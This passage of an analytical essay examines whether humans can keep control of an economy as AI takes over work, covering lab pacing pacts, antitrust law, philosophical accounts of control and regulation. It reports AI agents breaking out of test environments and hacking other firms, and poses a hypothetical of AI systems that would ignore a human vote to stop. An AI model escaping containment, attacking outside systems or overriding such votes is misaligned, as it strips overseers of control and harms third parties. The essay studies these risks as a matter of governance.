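The leading AI companies also had this problem in 2026. They were increasingly delegating AI research to their own models, and many of their staff feared recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better versions of themselves faster than people can understand or control them.

Each AI company can refuse to press on. OpenAI paused its own model training after its agents broke out of a test environment and hacked other firms in July, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). In a prisoner's dilemma, each party does better by pressing on, whatever the others do, though all would do better if all stopped.

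In the letter "Pacing the Frontier", published on 28 July, employees of frontier AI companies wrote that each company and country is under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow", and that the world lacks the tools to pace the whole frontier deliberately. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop those tools, but did not ask anybody to slow down yet. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter, which the blogger thezvi reprinted with 1,224 employee signatures in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*.

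Concern for safety, as well as profit, can keep a company from pausing. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, notes that each company may believe it is more careful than its competitors and conclude that it should keep going. Such a company would expect pausing alone to make the world less safe and itself poorer. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute, which works on catastrophic risks from technology, called for a six-month pause and gathered tens of thousands of signatures, but no company paused.

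On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive proposed three steps in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). He committed the company only to the first, which was to give outside evaluators access like that of employees. This matters for the later steps because companies can't rely on each other's promises without some way of checking them. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. The third step was coordination with authoritarian governments. Amodei warned that some useful kinds of coordination between companies were "legally challenging" and would need government support.

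Within a week, four paying subscribers sued the companies on behalf of subscribers nationwide, Huamani (2026) reported for the Associated Press in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*. They alleged that the companies had illegally agreed to slow down, largely through Amodei's essay and the supportive public replies from the heads of the other three on the same day. They also cited the July letter. The plaintiffs said they objected to companies agreeing to slow down, which would give subscribers less for their money, but not to any company slowing down for safety by itself.

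This is almost the reverse of the third premise. If the plaintiffs are right, the law lets each company stop, and lets them all stop if each decides to separately, but does not let them promise each other that they will. However, a court might well find that a few public statements of support do not amount to an agreement.

A more effective agreement to pause would carry more legal risk. Felstead explains that US courts usually condemn agreements between competitors to limit output without considering the reasons for them. A company that pauses on its own runs little risk, because there is no agreement. But the commitments, compliance checks and penalties for cheating that would make a joint pause hold also help to prove that an agreement exists. Courts may also reject safety as a defence, as the Supreme Court did when an association of engineers argued that competitive bidding would endanger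 the public.

One reason for this suspicion is that the September essay came from the company that was winning the race, as Karpf (2026) points out in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, which objects to the industry regulating itself. Slowing everyone down could help a leader stay ahead. The subscribers are in the same position as the customers in the earlier example who saved 1,500 when the firms delegated. A pact among companies gives them control, but their customers and the public may want something else.

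A law would avoid much of this. As Felstead says, if a statute required developers to stop when a model crossed some danger threshold, obeying it would plainly not be a conspiracy. Even the plaintiffs accept that companies may ask for regulation or for an exemption from antitrust law. Amodei had asked for a narrow waiver for safety conversations, while Sam Altman of OpenAI said the work did not have to wait for one. But Donald Trump rejected calls for regulation, and the Republican senator Josh Hawley said there was "no world" in which he would agree to an exemption for such powerful companies.

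### What one company can do alone

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) outlined possible legislation in November. It would include risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and pacing of the frontier as a whole. He still called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable".

Anthropic also took two steps by itself, according to *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026). It delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to improve security and alignment. It will also refuse to delegate some research to its newest models: for 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research on making later models more capable. Amodei called the six-week delay very substantial, since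 the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

The mathematician Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds the 14 days hopelessly inadequate. On his optimistic assumption that the dangerous stretch lasts another six generations of Anthropic's models, waiting 14 days each time would add 12 weeks in total. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, notes that Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days, which over six generations would add about a year to a year and a half. The difference gives some idea of how much more delay a company will propose for everyone than it will take on alone.

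Perhaps a firm that refuses alone loses less than the example suggests. Amodei thinks there is a "race to the top", in which a company that adopts a responsible practice attracts better recruits and its competitors then copy the practice. In the harsh version, a firm would refuse alone if the gain in reputation were worth more than 9.8 to it. According to Parekh, Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading on the day of the November announcement, so investors at least did not punish it. But the announced step was small, and share prices move for many reasons.

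The overall pace is less encouraging. In early November, between the two essays, ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) reported that Anthropic was developing its AI systems twice as fast as the year before. Like the firms, a company can sincerely want everyone to slow down and still speed up.

### Control that a group has to hold

The weapons-derived standard doesn't directly address whether people could stop, because it is based on guidance control rather than regulative control. The philosophers had good reason to focus on guidance control, since they wanted to know when a person is responsible for what has already happened.

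Suppose the firms vote every year on whether to keep delegating, and a large majority always votes to continue. Unknown to them, a clause in their contracts with the AI suppliers would cancel any vote to stop. The firms are like the driver with the broken steering. The clause makes no difference to who is to blame for last year's delegation, because it never took effect. But it matters more than all the votes in deciding whether humans have kept control of their economy.

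The tracking condition arguably already deals with this, since the outcome would not change if the votes did. But AI systems could also meet that condition among themselves without anyone being able to overrule them. For an economy, it seems better to add a separate requirement of joint regulative control, meaning that the people concerned can stop or change the arrangement together, given what they can reasonably expect of one another.

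Weapons negotiators never had to specify that people must be able to stop together, because a commander with an off switch already has regulative control. In an economy, one person's power to stop isn't enough to provide that control.

The requirement could easily be too strong. Van de Poel and Sand observe that if being responsible for a future outcome means being able to ensure it under all conditions, it requires regulative control, which few people have over anything important. They consider a milder idea from the political philosopher Robert Goodin, in which seeing to it that something happens means making sure a suitable process is under way, checking on it from time to time, and changing or replacing it if it stops working. A society could meet this standard without controlling every result, but it would need the power to change the process, which the firms as they stand don't have.

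Van de Poel and Sand also think that people, such as Greta Thunberg and Nelson Mandela, sometimes take on a responsibility before they have the control to go with it, and gain some control as a result. The employees who signed the July letter may be a modest example. They couldn't slow the industry, but they made it easier for each company to believe that the others might agree to slow down.

While the 100 firms had trained staff, they could all have gone back to doing the work themselves if they had found a way to agree. Once the remaining workers can staff only 30 firms, an agreement to go back would come too late for the other 70. By then, delegation to AI has taken away an option the firms once had. "Loss" may be the wrong word for their situation at the start, though, if past societies couldn't stop their economies at will either.

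## Who could be in control of an economy, and whether anyone was before AI

Humans can lose control of an economy by delegating to AI only if some person or body had that control before. The candidates are individuals, firms, states and humanity as a whole. To pass the two tests from the weapons debate, a candidate must have reasons that the economy could track, and must understand the economy well enough that we could trace outcomes back to the candidate.

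Individuals act for reasons, and some, such as economists, understand the economy fairly well. But a private person decides only what to buy, where to work and how to vote, and none of these choices determines an economy-wide total. The few people who can change such a total, such as the head of a central bank, do so through an office and lose that power when they leave it. The control seems to belong to the institution, so we need to know whether an institution can have reasons and understanding of its own.

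### When a group is an agent

The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit think that some groups can be agents. In the version of their account in List's *Group Responsibility* (2019), an agent is anything that represents how things are, has aims, and can act on its surroundings to pursue those aims in light of what it represents. A firm with accounts, a strategy and a staff easily meets this definition, and even a thermostat just about does.

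List thinks firms are literally agents, because economists can't explain what firms do without treating them as agents, and we normally believe in whatever our best explanations need, such as gravity. Sceptics answer that a group's acts are only its members' acts added up. *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems* (2026) describes this as the view that collectives may have "aggregated" agency but never "conglomerated" agency. Both sides can still agree that a firm, unlike a crowd, has a procedure for reaching decisions.

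A group agent can be held responsible only if it can judge its choices morally and act on those judgments, has reasonable access to the relevant information, and controls what it does. List discusses the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise*, which sank in 1987, killing almost 200 people. An inquiry found sloppiness throughout the company, but no individual was held legally responsible to an extent that matched the harm. List would allow courts to hold such a company itself responsible. List suggests that a company too badly organised to meet the conditions for responsibility should not have a licence to run ferries.

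At the other extreme is an unforeseeable crush of pedestrians in a town centre that injures people although nobody did anything wrong. The pedestrians are not an agent, and List thinks there is no responsibility to assign. Even if we dislike that result, it doesn't follow that some group must be responsible.

The hundred firms fall between these cases. Each is an agent with reasons, information and control, but only within its own business. Together they resemble the pedestrians, except that someone could have foreseen the harm. Cooperating would not automatically make them a single agent. In *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, List says that when workers strike or villagers provide a public good together, the agents are still the individuals. So a pact between firms might prevent the collapse without being able to keep controlling the industry. To do that, it would need some way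 to form a view of the industry and revise its aims, such as a council with a staff.

A state has all this. It collects statistics, sets aims in laws and budgets, and has officials to carry them out. Disagreement among its members doesn't stop it from being an agent, but does make its reasons harder to identify. Suppose a government will limit delegation to AI if and only if delegation is shrinking the pool of trained workers, the shortage will do serious harm, and limits would work. Each of its three ministers doubts a different claim and accepts the other two. Each minister therefore opposes limits, yet each claim has a majority of two to one. If the ministers vote on the claims and act on the results, they will impose limits that none of them wants. List gives the same example with three judges and a contract.

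An economy that tracked this government's reasons would not track any minister's conclusion, let alone every citizen's. That may be worth accepting in order to have a procedure at all. Humanity as a whole has no such procedure, so under List's conditions it could not be in control of anything.

### Control as setting and achieving goals

Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, offer a rival account on which humanity can have control and lose it. They define control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals that are "not a foregone conclusion" and to achieve them reliably. Humanity doesn't control the sunrise, because it would happen anyway, and a lottery winner doesn't control the draw. Whoever sets the goals needs some system for achieving them, which may consist of machines, people or institutions. Control then has four requirements:

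- **Setting and resetting goals.** A tourist who is stuck in traffic can save the holiday by booking a later flight. One who refuses to change the plan may lose the whole trip.
- **A working control loop.** The system must repeatedly sense what is happening, decide what to do and intervene. The loop can break at any of these points, for example when a party plans its campaign around a poll from before a scandal.
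- **Enough variety of response.** This idea comes from the cybernetics pioneer W. Ross Ashby. A heater that copes with ordinary winters but not with a blizzard lacks the variety it needs. So does a powerful heater that someone has set never to run at full power.
- **Aligned sub-goals.** A delivery company loses control of a shipment if the driver steals it, even though the driver is fully in control of the truck.

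The last two requirements can conflict. A company that dictates every turn of the route keeps its drivers aligned, but they can't respond when a road closes.

Chin and colleagues insist on always asking who is in control and at what level. A delivery company that loses one truck can send another, so it keeps control of its deliveries. They also point out that disruption alone can make humans lose control, without any AI gaining it.

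They concede that humanity has no defined center of authority, no explicit objectives and no designed control loop. Its goals emerge from culture, markets and competition between ideas. They still think humanity can lose control gradually, as people and institutions make many local decisions to delegate, often for good reasons.

The definition of control begins with setting goals, so it is a little odd to credit humanity with goals that nobody set. Chin and colleagues allow us to infer a group's goals from its behaviour, as when we say that the field of mathematics aims to discover truths. But if an industry stops training beginners, we can't tell from its behaviour whether it has lost control of training or no longer has training as a goal, whereas an organised body can at least tell us which.

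### What the two accounts say about the firms

Before AI was available, each of the hundred firms could keep its result at 0 by carrying on as usual. In the harsh version, once the other 99 delegate, a firm loses at least 10 whatever it does. On Chin and colleagues' account, it no longer has the variety of response it needs to avoid a loss. It still controls its own operations, since its AI system does the work as instructed, but it has lost control over the more important goal of avoiding a loss. In this case, at least, we can identify the firm as a party that had some control and lost it.

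| Case | Tracking and tracing | Setting and achieving goals |
|---|---|---|
| Mild version: all delegate and gain 5 | Tracking fails, because they would have delegated in the harsh version too | Each firm is in control if the harm is unlikely to grow |
| Harsh version: all delegate and lose 10 | Both fail for the combined outcome | Each firm controls its operations but can't avoid a loss |
| Harsh version with a well-judged charge | Both hold if the charge-setter understands the effects and expects to answer for them | The charge-setter is in control while it can keep adjusting the charge |
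| AI systems limit delegation and would ignore a vote | The outcome responds to the harm but not to the firms' decision | The firms get a good result but can't reset the goal |

The accounts differ most over the mild version. Tracking depends on what the firms would do if the harm were greater, however unlikely that is, whereas Chin and colleagues ask whether the firms can cope with changes they might plausibly face.

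They also say that a decision-maker needs a good model of whatever it is trying to affect, which is close to the understanding that tracing requires, but they don't require it to expect blame from anyone, which is the second half of the tracing condition. They even count a sufficiently autonomous AI as able to set goals and be in control. This makes sense for an account of how people get what they want, but meaningful human control is also supposed to keep humans responsible.

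### The objection that nobody was ever in control

The example also works without AI. Employers were poaching each other's workers long before they had it. If a firm can stop training beginners and hire workers its competitors have trained, with the same gains and costs as in the harsh version, all the firms do it and end up at −10.

Markets have always produced results that nobody chose. The Great Depression went on for years even though almost everyone wanted it to end. The people who withdrew their savings or cancelled orders each had a sensible reason, but none of them both understood the combined result and had the power to stop it. People who bought cars likewise contributed to urban sprawl without intending to.

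Whether strict or relaxed, the tests don't show that AI causes a loss of control. If they are strict, the economies of the past fail them too, so AI has taken nothing away. If we relax them until the economy of 2015 passes because it had elections, courts and central banks, then an economy run largely by AI also passes, provided it still has those institutions.

Chin and colleagues cite a version of this objection, that we can't lose control of AI if we never had it. They also discuss social theorists who call control over political systems a fantasy because outsiders can disturb such a system but never direct it. These theorists recommend observing how a system works and shaping its conditions instead. Chin and colleagues reply that this is very close to what they mean by control. A central bank, for example, doesn't order anybody to borrow less, but it can raise interest rates. However,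 Chin and colleagues also say that losses of control are common and have a long history, which is more or less what the objector claims.

### Control by degrees

Most accounts of control allow for degrees, whereas the objection assumes that an economy is either under control or not. In the layoff model, for example, competition weakens but does not eliminate an industry's response to the harm from automation. Weakening that response further would still be a loss of control, even if the industry was never fully under control.

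This answers the logical part of the objection, but it doesn't show that AI reduces control, because AI could also increase it. A government that now learns about hiring from last quarter's survey might use AI to follow it week by week, which would help it detect a shortage. To show a loss of control, someone would have to find that a particular outcome responded less to people's reasons after they delegated than before.

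### What human participation added

Earlier economies needed people, which gave those people some influence over them. For this reason, the poaching and AI examples could look very different after ten years, even though they have the same numbers in the first. When firms poach, they still need trained workers, so wages rise and training eventually pays again. If AI later learns to do the experienced workers' jobs too, firms may never face a shortage of them, and will have no reason to resume training.

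But people can be needed without being in control. Slave economies depended on the labour of people who had no say in running them. Work gave people influence mainly where they could also quit, organise or vote, and even then it helped them block bad outcomes more than choose good ones.

Human decision-makers also tend to make different mistakes from one another, which makes it less likely that they all go wrong at once. Chin and colleagues worry that this protection disappears when everyone relies on a few similar models, and they cite an estimate that three companies had 88% of the market for businesses' direct access to language models in 2025. Suppose that in the threshold version, where the pool of workers collapses once 60 firms delegate, each firm has a 50% chance of delegating. If the managers decide independently, the chance of a collapse is about 3%. If they all follow the same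 model, and it has a 50% chance of recommending delegation, the chance of a collapse is 50%. On average, 50 firms delegate in both cases. The real difference would be smaller, because managers copy each other and hire the same consultants, but AI could still make an economy harder to control in this way even if its advice is no worse than a human's.

### When states stepped in

Chin and colleagues use the response to ozone depletion as an example of a control loop that worked for humanity as a whole. Manufacturers sold useful products containing chemicals called CFCs, customers bought them, and the chemicals thinned the ozone layer, though nobody had chosen that outcome. Scientists detected the damage, governments agreed to ban CFCs, the bans took effect, and the layer began to recover.

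This seems to be the best answer to the objection. The state of the ozone layer was an aggregate outcome of an economy without AI, and it passes the tests reasonably well. It changed because people had a reason to change it. Officials understood the problem and had to answer for their policies, and governments proved able to stop together. An economy without AI can therefore pass the tests on one outcome and fail on another. The tests are useful because they distinguish the ozone case from climate change, where many of the same governments signed the Kyoto Protocol and emissions kept rising.

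It also suggests that "control of the economy" is too broad a phrase, because states have controlled some outcomes and not others. AI would cause a loss of control if it left a state unable to correct a kind of outcome that the state could once have corrected. The gradual disempowerment thesis describes this kind of loss. This is still a forecast, but it specifies who had control and what they could do with it, unlike the general claim that "humanity" is losing control.

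### What a regulator would need

The European Union makes binding rules for a very large market, though it is not a state, and it has new powers over AI companies. In August 2026, The Next Web reported that since the 2nd of that month the EU's AI Act had let the European Commission evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their access to the market, and fine their providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. On 4 December, Reuters relayed a Bloomberg report that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI, possibly that month. Both companies had disclosed that their agents got out of test environments and hacked other systems.

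Those incidents involved particular systems with known makers, so the weapons-style questions about limits and responsibility fit them quite well. The case of the hundred firms is harder. Suppose again that four developers each supply 25 of them, and that the Commission keeps two developers' models off the market. Only 50 firms then delegate, below the threshold of 60. But if the other 50 can switch to the remaining two developers, all 100 will delegate again. Banning all four models would prevent the collapse but would also give up the 590 units that 59 firms could safely have gained. The firms need a limit on the number of delegations, and controlling which models are sold is a clumsy way to impose it.

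| What a regulator would need | Condition it serves | How far powers over models provide it |
|---|---|---|
| A publicly decided aim, such as keeping 41 firms training | Tracking | They don't set one for the economy |
| Prompt figures on delegation and a decent estimate of the harm | Both | Evaluating a model doesn't reveal how many beginners its customers hire |
| Power to limit delegation or charge for it | Tracking | Only indirectly, by restricting a model |
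| Officials who understand the combined outcome and expect to answer for it | Tracing | Officials may answer for decisions about models, but not for the total |

The regulator would also have to keep responding to whoever set the aim. If parliament decided that 20 firms training beginners were enough, the limit should change. If officials used AI to read the figures, some of them would need to be able to check its work. Otherwise the regulator too would gradually lose the understanding that tracing requires.

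Chin and colleagues suggest that the slowness of international institutions may be an advantage, because humanity should change its goals carefully. Slowness is sensible for changing goals, but it is dangerous in the rest of the loop, which has to catch a shortage in time. Even a fast regulator controls only its own market, and governments compete for business much as firms do.

### Governing society and completing tasks

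In November 2026, AI company leaders argued publicly about whether people should hand some of this authority to AI. In *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (Mills, 2026), Axios reported a consensus among some Anthropic employees that humanity will, and in many cases should, safely hand authority to superintelligent systems. It also cited past remarks by Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive. In February, he said that people would want to turn "life-critical, safety-critical cases" over to AI. In a 2024 essay, he described one possible economy in which AI systems distribute resources according to what they think makes sense to reward in humans. But he also said that people would want to stay in charge in many cases, even if they made worse decisions.

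Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that we should not accept a "handover" of society to AI. Sam Altman of OpenAI said he wanted people to have agency over the future. Neither named Anthropic. An Anthropic spokesperson said the company trains its model Claude not to undermine human oversight.

Amodei replied the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest he favoured surrendering human free will, and that AI should remain subject to "legitimate democratic processes" (Castro, 2026, *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*). Axios stood by its report. Amodei said it had blurred the difference between AI governing society, which he opposes, and AI completing a task from start to finish. His examples of tasks were driving a car, designing a cancer drug and writing software (also in Mills, 2026, *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will*). He thought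 greater autonomy was clearly desirable in many such cases. He also accused rival executives of repeating slogans about human control without making their products any different.

The distinction works well for one task at a time. A car that drives someone to work isn't governing anybody. But suppose AI systems at several banks decide a million business loan applications, a quarter of them from rural areas. If they approve 58% of the rural applications where loan officers would have approved 60%, rural businesses get 5,000 fewer loans. Each decision is a completed task and may be reasonable, but if a parliament had withdrawn credit from 5,000 rural businesses, we would call that governing.

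Amodei seems to recognise part of this problem, because he said it might make sense to slow or stop some deployments to limit job disruption. No single task disrupts a labour market, so somebody would need the authority to judge the combined effect of many. His critics leave a similar gap when they speak of a "handover". The word suggests a moment when people could say no, but the banks adopt their systems one at a time, and nobody is ever asked about the 5,000 loans.

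The historian Yuval Noah Harari, whom Castro quotes, fears that within 5 to 20 years people will no longer understand finance, politics or science. In that case, tracing would fail even if every AI system only completed tasks and no one had appointed any of them to govern.

Whether a million tasks completed by AI systems amount to governing therefore depends on what people can do about their combined effect. If a bank regulator can see the shortfall in rural lending, and parliament can order more lending and get it, the AI systems are carrying out tasks under a human government. If no one can see or change the pattern, the systems are in effect setting rural credit policy.
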